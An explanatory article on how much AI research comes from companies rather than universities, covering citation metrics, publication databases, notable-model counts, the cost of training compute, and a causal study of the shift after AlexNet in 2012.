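# Industry as a source of knowledge in AI research: computing power, data, talent and citations

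## What counts as industry research, and how is its influence measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the study of how to make computers do things that normally take human intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising a face or proving a theorem. Most of it today is machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples until it performs a task well, rather than following rules written by researchers. Universities long did most AI research. Over roughly the past fifteen years, companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have joined them, and company staff now produce many of the field's best-known results.

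How much of the field's knowledge comes from firms depends on what one counts. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), attributes over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry, but only 11.5% of the AI publications of 2024.

### Where AI researchers publish

In machine learning, conference papers carry the prestige that journal articles have in most other sciences. Researchers submit full-length papers to annual meetings such as NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) or ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), and other researchers review them. Many authors also post the manuscript as a preprint on arXiv, a free online repository, before peer review is finished, so that anyone can read and cite it at once. Journals still publish the most AI papers. For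 2024, Stanford HAI counted about 124,000 in journals, 62,500 in repositories and 62,000 at conferences, though some of those preprints will later become conference papers.

Companies use all of these outlets. They also publish technical reports about their own systems, usually without peer review and sometimes only on their own websites.

Formal publication is a poor guide to a paper's importance in AI research, and counting only conference and journal papers misses some influential work. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto researcher who had joined Google, posted a preprint with colleagues on "distillation", a way of getting a small neural network to reproduce most of the performance of a large one. Yue (2023) recounts in *I, Google* that a conference rejected the preprint and no journal published it. By May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations on Google Scholar.

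Researchers usually measure influence by citations, the references one paper makes to another, because they are public and dated, and a computer can count millions of them. A citation shows that a later author thought the earlier work worth naming, but not why. Authors cite a paper because they built on it, because it supplies a standard tool, because a reviewer asked, or because they think it is wrong. Citation counts also miss a paper's influence on products, since an engineer who turns a paper into a product cites nothing. Citations take years to accumulate, so any ranking of recent papers will shift.

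### Why economists expected firms to leave basic science alone

Basic research aims at understanding rather than a particular product. The economist Richard Nelson argued in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) that few firms have much reason to pay for it. In *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), he restated the core of his argument, that only a firm with many products and technologies can be reasonably sure of using some of the results, because nobody can predict what basic research will find.

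Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the argument its general form. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its worth before seeing it, and after seeing it they have no need to pay. Any buyer can also copy it at almost no cost and compete with the seller. Patents solve only part of this problem. If elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat, a rival who then tries chemically related metals is also using the discovery, but a patent law that made the rival pay a fair share would have to be impossibly intricate. Basic research suffers most, because its output is used mainly in other people's research. A firm could profit by keeping its findings secret, but that would slow everyone else's research. Research is also risky, and investors cannot fully insure against failure. Arrow concluded that private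 enterprise would spend too little on research, especially the most basic research, and that governments or other bodies outside the profit system would have to fund it. He observed that universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research.

This explains why somebody should subsidise basic science, but not why the work should happen in a university, since a government could just as well pay a company to do it. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, offered a reason that does not depend on copying. Scientists choose their own projects in a university, while the manager chooses them in a firm. Scientists value that choice, so a firm has to pay them extra to give it up.

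In the model, an idea must pass through several stages before it becomes a product. At each stage a scientist can follow the practical line, which advances the idea with probability *p*, or pursue something else, which does not. Scientists turn out to prefer the practical line with probability α. They will work for a wage *R* if they are free to choose which line to follow, and they want compensation worth *z* for doing work they would rather not do. *W* is the value of getting through the current stage.

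- A university pays *R*, and its scientist does the practical work only some of the time. The expected gain is α*pW* − *R*.
- A firm orders the practical work every time and pays for the chance that the order is unwelcome. The expected gain is *pW* − *R* − (1 − α)*z*.

The firm's gain minus the university's is (1 − α)(*pW* − *z*). With one scientist on the job, the firm therefore does better whenever *pW*, the expected value of focused effort, exceeds *z*, the price of a scientist's freedom. Near the end of a project, *W* is very large and the firm does better by a wide margin. Near the beginning, *W* is small because much can still go wrong.

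Aghion and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages all succeed. At the tenth stage, salaries hardly matter. At the first, if the chance of clearing the other nine is one in a thousand, success is worth only about $10 million. Paying $200,000 for a company scientist instead of $100,000 for an academic may then not be worthwhile, even if the academic sometimes works on something else. As evidence that freedom has a price, they cite a 2004 study by Scott Stern of new biology PhDs who held several job offers at once. Offers that promised freedom to pursue one's own research, or encouraged publication, paid substantially less.

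### Bell Labs, and the puzzle of AI

The standard exception is Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. Its scientists invented the transistor and discovered the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Nelson studied the labs around 1960, when they employed about 11,000 people. Most of the scientists and engineers developed telephone or military equipment, but about 500 formed a research staff that was largely free to choose its own problems. He judged that only the best universities matched the research staff's publications in quantity and quality.

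Bell fits the theory better than its reputation as an exception suggests. AT&T had the broad technological base that Nelson's argument requires. Its laboratory did not pay especially well by industrial standards, yet it recruited people who would have refused any other company, as one would expect if researchers accept freedom in place of higher wages. That freedom had limits. Management steered research mainly through hiring, employing no geneticists and few organic chemists. It would also eventually speak to a researcher who strayed too far for too long, as it did even to Karl Jansky, the founder of radio astronomy.

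Other large American firms ran serious laboratories, but most later pulled back. Arora and Belenzon (2023), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, date the heyday of the corporate lab from the 1930s to the 1980s. Many of those labs belonged to big companies in concentrated industries, where few rivals could exploit what they published. Between 1985 and 2015, the share of American business R&D spending that went to research rather than development fell from about 30% to under 20%. Scientists at the chemical company DuPont published 749 articles in 1994 and 245 in 2015. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, find that the retreat was greatest in the physical sciences.

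Industry's rise in AI came while large firms were leaving science in other fields, and Arora and Belenzon name AI as a field where the corporate lab still flourishes. Yue describes how firms steer researchers toward commercially useful problems, in line with the older theory, but also supply data, engineers and computing power that a university may not have. The older theory mostly left out these resources. In 1962, Arrow thought individual talent mattered a good deal more than the firm, provided that researchers could rent the equipment they needed, a condition that seems much more important now.

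The theory also relied on a sharp distinction between basic and applied work, which Nelson later partly abandoned. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that in his early paper he had been partly captive to the idea that basic researchers take no interest in applications. He listed computer science among the fields where people seek both deep understanding and practical results. He also thought that market failure alone was a weak explanation of universities. If a machine learning finding can be in a product within months, the example of the ten-stage drug fits the field poorly, and the case for keeping early work out of firms weakens. That makes AI less of a paradox, though it hardly explains why firms would publish their results.

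### Sorting papers by sector

Researchers measuring industry's influence usually classify papers by affiliation, the employer each author lists under the title. An *industry paper* has only company affiliations, an *academic paper* has only university affiliations, and a *hybrid paper* has both. An *industry-funded paper* acknowledges company funding, whoever employs its authors, so an academic paper can also be industry-funded. Government laboratories and nonprofit institutes fit none of the first three labels, and researchers either give them their own categories or leave them out.

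Studies define industry research differently. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, separate company, university and mixed papers. They note that Klinger and colleagues, in a 2020 study of some 90,000 preprints, distinguished only between papers with and without company participation, which counts every mixed paper as industry research. This choice can greatly change how much research is attributed to industry.

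In a hypothetical set of ten papers, four have only university authors, and one of those four acknowledges a company grant. Two have only company authors. Three are hybrids with four authors each. The first hybrid has one company author, the second has two and the third has three. The tenth paper lists no affiliations.

| Counting rule | Credit to industry | Share of all ten | Share of the nine with known affiliations |
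|---|---|---|---|
| All authors at companies | 2 | 20% | 22% |
| Each paper divided among its authors | 3.5 | 35% | 39% |
| At least one company author | 5 | 50% | 56% |
| A company author or company money | 6 | 60% | 67% |

The same ten papers yield an industry share anywhere from a fifth to two thirds. Nobody has made a mistake in any row.

Researchers who work for a university and a company at the same time also make it harder to separate industry research from academic research. Färber and Tampakis found just 18 papers in their data on which an author gave both a company and a university. Yue looked for AI researchers who publish with both university and company teams, and identified 3,965, with 77,847 papers between them. The difference is partly due to the data, but following people across papers also helps identify dual affiliations, because someone with two employers may name only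 one on a given paper.

### Counting citations

The simplest measure of influence is the raw citation count. By this measure, a 2016 paper with 300 citations scores three times as high as a 2021 paper with 100. But the older paper has had five more years to accumulate citations, and it may come from a field where researchers cite more work.

*Field-weighted citations* correct for field and publication year by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers that share both. Suppose the average 2019 paper has 40 citations in machine learning and 6 in logic. A machine-learning paper from that year with 60 citations scores 60/40 = 1.5, while a logic paper with 12 citations scores higher, at 12/6 = 2, despite having a fifth as many citations.

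Scores based on average citations can mislead because a few papers collect very many citations and most collect hardly any. If nine papers have 2 citations each and a tenth has 182, the average is 20, so the nine score 0.1 each and the tenth scores 9.1. One highly cited paper can therefore greatly raise a whole company's score. To limit this, Färber and Tampakis also rank papers by citations and give each one between 1 point, for the less-cited half, and 6 points, for the top 1%, with steps at the 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles. A random group of papers should average 1.91. A group of ten with five papers in the bottom half, three between the 75th and 90th percentiles and two in the top 1% averages (5 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 6)/10 = 2.6, well above chance. That score would be the same if the group's best paper had ten times as many citations.

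The *h-index* of a set of papers, usually one person's or one institution's, is the largest number h such that h of the papers have at least h citations each. A researcher whose six papers have 50, 18, 7, 4, 3 and 0 citations has an h-index of 4, because four papers have at least 4 citations but only three have at least 5. The index would still be 4 if the most cited paper had 5,000 citations instead of 50. It therefore favours long, steady careers over a single breakthrough, and a lab that has published three papers cannot score above 3, however important they are.

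All of these measure how much later authors cite a work. The disruption index instead measures whether later authors cite the work without also citing its references.

### The databases and what they miss

No one has a complete register of AI research. The citation studies mostly draw on a few large databases, and each has holes.

Färber and Tampakis used a July 2021 copy of Microsoft Academic Graph, which held records of more than 260 million publications of all kinds and had good coverage of the conferences where AI researchers publish. They began with about 520,000 AI papers. More than half of the authors had no recorded affiliation, and Färber and Tampakis could not match about a fifth of the rest to the register they used to tell companies from universities. That left 315,000 papers, then 230,000 after they sorted them into company, university and mixed groups, and finally about 77,000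 when they kept only journal and conference papers from 2012 onward. Limiting the set to journals and conferences excluded over a third of the companies' documents, which were patents and other items, but less than a tenth of the universities' documents.

OpenAlex is an open catalogue that continues a dataset Microsoft discontinued. Stanford HAI has used it since 2025, with software that identifies AI papers from titles, abstracts and similar information. The share of AI publications for which the author's country was unknown jumped to 39% in 2024, probably because of changes in the records. Stanford HAI's sector shares leave out papers with unknown affiliations, so the 11.5% for industry is a share of the papers with known ones. OpenAlex also infers some missing affiliations from an author's recent publications, which could credit a university with work by someone who has just left for a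 company.

Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier, mainly covers peer-reviewed journal articles. Its data are cleaner, but it leaves out a good deal of AI research, which is published largely at conferences and as preprints.

Missing affiliations may bias comparisons between companies and universities, since there is no strong reason to assume that they are equally common among both groups of authors. Gaps in the coverage of technical reports are more one-sided, because a report that exists only on a company's website may have no entry in these databases, or an entry without authors, even when thousands of papers cite it. Counts of papers therefore probably understate what companies contribute, especially for recent large models.

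Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of notable models that its staff select because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or were heavily cited. The list can include a commercial system whose maker has not disclosed its size or training data. It had 95 entries for 2025, but it is hand-picked and, as Stanford HAI warns, not a census. Setting records has become expensive, so such a list leans toward organisations that can afford to try. It has no separate entries for theorems, data sets or better training methods, even when many of the listed models depend on them.

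## How much AI research comes from firms, and when did their share grow?

In 2000, 22% of papers at leading AI conferences had a company co-author. That figure comes from the research behind *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, an article for MIT's business school in which Eastwood writes that universities and companies split AI research "fairly evenly" until the early 2000s. The split in papers was not even. Eastwood may have had spending or staff in mind, but gives no figure to support the claim.

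### AlexNet and Google's purchase of DNNresearch

Accounts of companies' rapid expansion in AI research usually start with AlexNet, a program that Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built in 2012 with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. It recognised objects in photographs much more accurately than earlier systems. AlexNet was a deep neural network, which means that it passed each image through several layers of simple calculations, whose settings it had learned from labelled examples. Its success persuaded much of the field to adopt this approach, known as deep learning.

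The three researchers incorporated a company, DNNresearch, in the same year, and Google bought it in March 2013. The University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013) says Google bought the company for its research on deep neural networks, and mentions no product. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between Google and the university. The deal also supported Hinton's graduate students in Toronto and protected their freedom to choose their research. *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), by the news agency AFP, reports that Hinton said he wanted to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation" at Google.

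If papers are counted by affiliation, AlexNet counts as university research, while later work by the same people, including Hinton's 2015 preprint on distillation, counts wholly or partly as Google's. Some of the growth in industry's share therefore comes from established researchers moving to firms.

### The measurements of Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published the best-known measurements of the shift in the journal *Science* in 2023. They added some detail in *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They attribute the change to companies' greater access to computing power, data and skilled researchers, and measured its results in papers, large models and test scores.

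Ahmed and colleagues measured the share of papers at ten leading AI conferences that had at least one company co-author. It rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. They got substantially similar results with other definitions of an industry paper, so the upward trend probably does not depend on the definition.

Larger author teams could still account for part of the growth. Suppose that 10% of all authors work for companies and that authors team up at random. A paper with two authors then has a 19% chance of including someone from a company (1 − 0.9²), and a paper with five authors has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵). The share of papers with a company author would roughly double, with no change in the proportion of authors who work for companies. In practice people mostly work with colleagues from their own sector, which weakens the effect. For AI preprints from 2021 to 2025, Maganur and Kejriwal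 (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, found far fewer papers with authors from different sectors than random teams of the same sizes would produce. Dividing credit for each paper among its authors would avoid the problem.

Companies' share grew much more among large models. Ahmed and colleagues found that companies built 11% of the year's ten biggest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, using three-year averages. They measured size by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, as a rough stand-in for both capability and computing power.

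They also tracked who held the best score on 20 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models on tasks such as image recognition, machine translation and robotics. Companies, either alone or with university partners, led 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 on. On sentiment analysis, which means judging the emotional tone of a text, universities led 77% of the time until 2017, but from 2020 they never led without a company partner.

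The Brookings article reports that, across 20 benchmarks, companies led 26% of the time in 2013 and 90% in 2022. If they averaged 62% over the whole period before 2017, most of the rise from 26% to that level must have come between 2014 and 2016, just after Google bought DNNresearch. This is some of the better evidence for treating 2012 and 2013 as a turning point. However, a company that is a tenth of a point ahead of a university for a year counts as leading for the whole year, so these percentages exaggerate how far behind universities were.

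### Company participation in papers levelled off around 2020

*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) covers 20,549 papers from two large general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023. Yamauchi and Katsurai extracted affiliations directly from the PDFs because the usual databases often omit them. The share of hybrid industry-academia papers barely changed until 2017, rose to a peak around 2020 and 2021, and then fell.

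The share of papers with a company author peaked at about the same time in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports a peak of 36% in 2022. Much of the earlier growth came from one conference, EMNLP, where company papers increased sharply from 2016.

Preprints suggest a plateau rather than a decline in firms' share. Maganur and Kejriwal collected papers in arXiv's artificial intelligence category and used a language model to sort them by their authors' affiliations. Among the papers they could classify, 38% had a company author in 2021 and 35% in 2025, but they could not classify about a third of the papers in either year. They checked 50 of these from each year by hand and found company authors on just under 30% of the 2021 sample and 38% of the 2025 sample. Applying those rates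 to all the unclassified papers gives an overall share of about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025, a difference too small to be meaningful with such small samples.

Companies can publish more papers even while their share stays flat or falls. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. On arXiv, the number of classified papers with a company author tripled, from 3,257 in 2021 to 10,035 in 2025, but the number of academic papers grew about as fast.

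### Why credible figures run from about 11% to above 90%

In Stanford HAI's most recent statistics, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 (91.6%) but only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. Of the other eight models, five came from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other kinds of organisation, and one from academia alone. Academia produced 68.1% of the publications, government institutions 12.4% and nonprofits 4.6%. Companies' share of publications was higher in the two countries that lead in AI, at about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China.

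In smaller studies, firms' share of papers falls between these extremes or below both. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers Brazil's main AI conference from 2015 to 2025, where 74 of 1,032 papers, or 7.2%, had a company co-author. Itaú Unibanco, a bank, contributed to 13 papers, the most of any company.

| What was counted | What counts as industry | Years | Industry share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
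| Language-processing papers | Company authors only | 2000–2024 | 2.7% | *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* |
| Language-processing papers | Any company author | 2000–2024 | 27.6% | *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* |
| Papers at a Brazilian conference | Any company author | 2015–2025 | 7.2% | *Eleven Years of BRACIS* |
| AI preprints on arXiv | Company authors only | 2025 | 9% | Maganur and Kejriwal |
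| AI preprints on arXiv | Any company author | 2025 | 35% | Maganur and Kejriwal |
| AI publications in all venues | Publications attributed to industry | 2024 | 11.5% | Stanford HAI |
| Papers at ten leading conferences | Any company author | 2020 | 38% | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Notable models | Models attributed to industry | 2025 | 91.6% | Stanford HAI |
| Ten largest models | Models built by companies | 2021, three-year average | 96% | Ahmed and colleagues |

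Estimates of industry's share can differ tenfold depending on what counts as an industry paper. Of the language-processing papers, 1,574 had only company authors, while 16,226 had at least one company author. On arXiv, the difference is nearly fourfold. Most papers with a company author therefore also have authors from outside companies. Yamauchi and Katsurai checked who was first author on such collaborations at AAAI and IJCAI, and concluded that academia led most of them. A single company co-author seems a weak reason to credit such a paper to industry.

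The share of papers with company authors varies with where the papers were published, even when the definition stays the same. The Brazilian study and that of Ahmed and colleagues both count any paper with at least one company author, yet the share is 7.2% in the Brazilian study and 38% in the other. Companies publish disproportionately at the most prestigious international conferences, while Stanford HAI's 11.5% also includes thousands of journal articles from universities that rarely appear at those conferences. People who read mainly leading conference papers will therefore see company authors far more often than the share for all publications suggests.

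Neither of these choices brings firms' share of papers anywhere near 90%. Their share gets that high only when the count is of notable models instead of papers. A university group can write a good paper about a small experiment or a model that someone else trained, but it has to build a model to appear on Epoch AI's list of notable models.

### How Epoch AI chooses notable models

A model has several ways onto the list. According to Epoch AI, it qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

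- More than 5,000 citations.
- A training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher.
- More than a million monthly users.
- The best performance so far, usually on a recognised benchmark.
- Comparable historical significance.
- A judgement by Epoch AI's staff that it is at least as notable as models that meet the other conditions.

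The citation threshold is not entirely clear, since Epoch AI also gives it as 1,000 in its description of the database.

Few universities can spend millions of dollars training a model or attract a million users a month, so two of these conditions favour companies. The citation condition best suits academic work, but citations take time to accumulate, whereas an expensive commercial model qualifies on the day it comes out. Stanford HAI used a copy of the list from 12 February 2026, when a model released the previous November had had about three months to collect 5,000 citations. Epoch AI also monitors the leading labs closely and tries to add their most prominent releases within days, while less prominent models can take months. Academia's share for 2025 may therefore rise a little as Epoch AI adds more entries.

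Epoch AI's labels also hide some university work. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* explains that a model counts as a collaboration only when companies and universities each supply at least 30% of the authors. If 75 of a model's 100 authors work for a company and 25 for a university, the model counts as industry. If the numbers are reversed, it counts as academic. This threshold is far stricter than the "any company author" rule for papers.

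Only a very large bias would overturn the result, however. If Epoch AI had missed 30 academic models from 2025, companies would still have made 87 of 125, or 70%. Coverage of earlier decades is a bigger problem. The database holds only 215 models from before 2010, mostly ones mentioned in textbooks and reviews, so comparisons with that period are unreliable.

The 96% from Ahmed and colleagues and the 91.6% from Stanford HAI are not independent, because they draw on related data. Ahmed and colleagues took their model data from a 2022 study of computing trends, and that study's dataset later grew into Epoch AI's database. Their benchmark results are a better cross-check, because they depend on test scores rather than on someone's choice of important models. The company share in those results is also about 90%.

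### Which companies lead

Three companies made 44% of the notable models released in 2025. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Anthropic followed with seven and xAI with five. China's DeepSeek and South Korea's LG made four each. Meta made three, as did each of the Chinese companies ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu. By country, the United States produced 50 of the models, China 30 and South Korea five.

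Over the whole period from 2014 to 2025, Google, including its subsidiary DeepMind, made 191 notable models, more than twice as many as Meta with 86. OpenAI made 59, Microsoft 42 and the chip designer Nvidia 29. Tsinghua and Stanford made 26 each, the most of any university and one more than Alibaba. Chinese companies have recently moved up, while Meta has fallen back. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an analysis of company research, still had Google, OpenAI and Meta ahead on the main measures.

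Company rankings by number of papers depend heavily on the conference. Among the hybrid papers at AAAI and IJCAI between 2010 and 2023, Yamauchi and Katsurai found 612 from Microsoft Research Asia, 544 from Alibaba, 407 from the rest of Microsoft's research staff and 203 from Tencent. Huawei, Baidu and the online retailer JD.com were also in the top ten. Google had only 57. Nationality is also hard to assign here, since Microsoft Research Asia is based in China but belongs to an American company.

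The pattern is almost reversed in machine-learning papers. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), Google is far ahead in these papers with 348 collaborations, and no Chinese company is in the top 15. In the study's separate group of general AI papers, SenseTime, a Chinese company known for image recognition, is among the top five company collaborators with 371. A ranking from a single conference or subfield is therefore weak evidence of which company does the most AI research.

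Many more companies publish AI research than build notable models. *Where are companies publishing AI papers*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts 705 companies with at least one AI publication. Only 13 companies had two or more notable models in 2025.

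## What do computing power and data let firms do that universities cannot?

Building one of the best AI models takes computing power (*compute*) and data in quantities that very few organisations can afford. Firms have far more of both than universities do. How much that matters for research depends on which questions need that much compute and data, and on how much of them universities can borrow.

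### Why research came to depend on scale

A computer trains a neural network by repeatedly feeding it examples, measuring the error in its answers, and adjusting its parameters to reduce that error slightly. For a language model, the number of calculations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the training text. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 300 billion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²¹ calculations, which would take one A100, a chip from 2020 that is common in universities, more than two months. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the number of calculations.

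The A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that companies first developed for video games. Before 2012, most AI researchers used general-purpose chips, and the compute behind leading models doubled about every two years. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, argue that researchers were then on a fairly equal footing, because they had similar hardware and competed mainly on ideas. After 2012 they moved to GPUs, and then to more and more GPUs at once. Compute for notable models now doubles roughly every five months, according to Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*

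Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls by about a tenth each time the computing power used to train it grows tenfold. A lab can therefore buy improvements fairly reliably, but each one costs ten times as much as the last.

Some results also appear only when a system is large enough. Neural networks were decades old in 2012, when AlexNet provided the first compelling evidence that they would work on large problems. This was possible because GPUs made it practical to train a big network on a big collection of images. Someone with the same idea and much slower hardware might reasonably have given up on it.

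Part of a sudden improvement in a model's test results can come from how researchers score the test. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 80% of the time will get the final answer right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Scoring only final answers can therefore make steady progress on the steps look like a leap. This matters to universities because when progress is steady, small experiments can help predict the results of large ones.

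Training a model also costs the same whether one person or a billion people use it. A company can recover that cost from customers, but a university has no comparable income from a model.

### One training run against a university's budget

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date. That figure was under a million dollars a decade ago and had reached hundreds of millions by July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. A tenfold rise in about three years is closer to doubling annually, so growth may have slowed a little.

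Suppose a frontier run costs $300 million, a round figure within Poleg's range. Allen and Taufer give several figures for American universities' annual spending on computing research. Some cover R1 universities, the most research-intensive class, with separate figures for those in states that have long received little federal research money. Another covers departments that award PhDs.

| Who is spending | Computing research spending per year | Years of spending to equal one $300 million run |
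|---|---|---|
| Median R1 university in a low-funded state, 2024 | $6.1 million | 49 |
| Median R1 university elsewhere, 2024 | $14.9 million | 20 |
| Department at the 90th percentile, 2025 | $45.5 million | 6.6 |

These budgets pay for all computing research, including salaries and students, so no university could spend the whole sum on one model. The $300 million also covers only the final run's electricity and a share of the hardware's cost, not the researchers or the failed attempts.

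OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The rest went on work such as running experiments at various sizes, generating artificial training data, and training models that OpenAI never released. At the median for R1 universities outside the low-funded states, $5 billion would pay for a year of computing research at about 336 universities. Allen and Taufer's analysis includes only 146 R1 universities.

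Most academics do not want to build a commercial chatbot, so the more relevant loss is the experiments they cannot run. A company can try an idea at several model sizes and learn where it fails, while a university group may have to choose one size and hope that the result holds at others.

### Who owns the largest clusters

Universities and governments used to own most of the top AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that companies' share of the total performance of known AI supercomputers rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to 15%. The true shift may be larger, since companies are less likely than public bodies to publish details of their systems.

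Within industry, ownership of computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. As of November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is New Carlisle, which can supply its computing hardware with about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 follows with 946 and Stargate Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI infers the sites' capacities partly from satellite images of cooling equipment and expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

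AI labs often use data centres that other companies own. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle data centre and OpenAI uses Oracle's Abilene site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a faster successor to the A100. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together these make up over a third of the world total, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million, though the uncertainty is wide, especially for Google and Meta.

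OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so Arrow's 1962 condition that researchers should be able to rent their equipment is, in a sense, met. But OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, for research and for serving its users, and a rental market does little for universities that cannot afford to use it.

### What happened after 2012

Companies' compute and their share of papers rose together, but so did much else in AI. Ahmed and Wahed were the first to attempt a causal test. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were on AI, including NeurIPS, ICML and the main meetings on computer vision and language. The other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering, mobile computing and algorithms, which deep learning had affected much less.

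They treated AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest, a competition to recognise objects in photographs, as a shock that affected AI conferences but had little effect on others. The surprise matters because if companies had expected the breakthrough and hired for it in advance, a change after 2012 would be harder to attribute to it.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of deep learning with everything else that changed in computer science. Ahmed and Wahed instead used the *generalized synthetic control method*, which estimates what each AI conference would have looked like without the breakthrough. It works in three steps:

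1. Use the other 47 conferences to find trends that run through computer science as a whole.
2. Use the years before 2012 to estimate how strongly each AI conference responded to each trend.
3. Carry those trends forward past 2012 to predict the AI conference's papers, and subtract the prediction from the real number.

The predicted number of papers from some group, such as large firms, at conference *i* in year *t* is α*ᵢ* + η*ₜ* + β*xᵢₜ* + λ*ᵢfₜ*. Here α*ᵢ* is the conference's usual level, η*ₜ* is a change common to all conferences that year, and *xᵢₜ* is the conference's total number of papers. The last term multiplies a shared trend, *fₜ*, by the conference's own sensitivity to it, λ*ᵢ*. If the prediction for a conference is 26 papers from large firms and the actual number is 70, the estimated effect is 44 papers.

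The estimates for the period after 2012 differ greatly by group:

| Group with at least one author on the paper | Estimated change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| All firms | +46.6 |
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 |
| All firms except the ten largest technology companies | +19.9 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear change |
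| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

Large companies outside technology had no measurable gain. For large technology firms, the gap between actual and predicted paper counts was small at first, grew quickly from about 2016, and reached around 180 papers per conference in 2019. Training on many GPUs at once became common around the same time, which fits the idea that compute was responsible.

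Firms increased their conference output mostly by writing papers with universities. These joint papers rose by about 41 per conference per year, compared with about 8 for papers by firms alone. Joint papers with the top 50 universities rose by 26, while those with universities ranked 301–500 rose by only 4.

The method passed several checks. Ahmed and Wahed ran it on two software engineering conferences, where deep learning should have had little effect, and found no effect. They also reran it as if the breakthrough had come in 2009 and found no significant jump between then and 2012. The results were much the same when they identified elite universities using rankings from 2011, which the boom could not have affected.

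When credit for each paper was divided among its authors, universities ranked 51–200 also showed significant losses. They probably looked stable in the main estimates partly because of joint papers with stronger institutions.

### What the test cannot separate

The tests offer fairly convincing evidence that deep learning favoured firms and elite universities, but much less convincing evidence that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made large data sets and a small group of trained specialists more valuable, and it gave companies a commercial reason to care about the field. These changes and the growing need for compute began at about the same time, so the method estimates their combined effect.

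Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of compute by adding OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute used to train the best-known models to their analysis. After 2012, more compute was associated with more papers from firms, slightly more from elite universities and fewer from universities ranked below 100. But each year has only one compute figure, which is the same for every institution, so salaries, investment or the number of AI start-ups, which also rose, would probably have given a similar result.

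In abstracts at the AAAI conference, large technology firms wrote more about deep learning, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and computational cost. This difference could arise because researchers at those universities lacked computing power, or because they had trained in the older methods and had no colleague to teach them deep learning.

Computing power alone does not easily explain the success of elite universities. Ahmed and Wahed say that these universities lacked compute and large data sets, yet they gained almost as many papers as the technology firms. Access to companies' machines through joint projects could explain part of that gain, but skilled people could explain it just as well.

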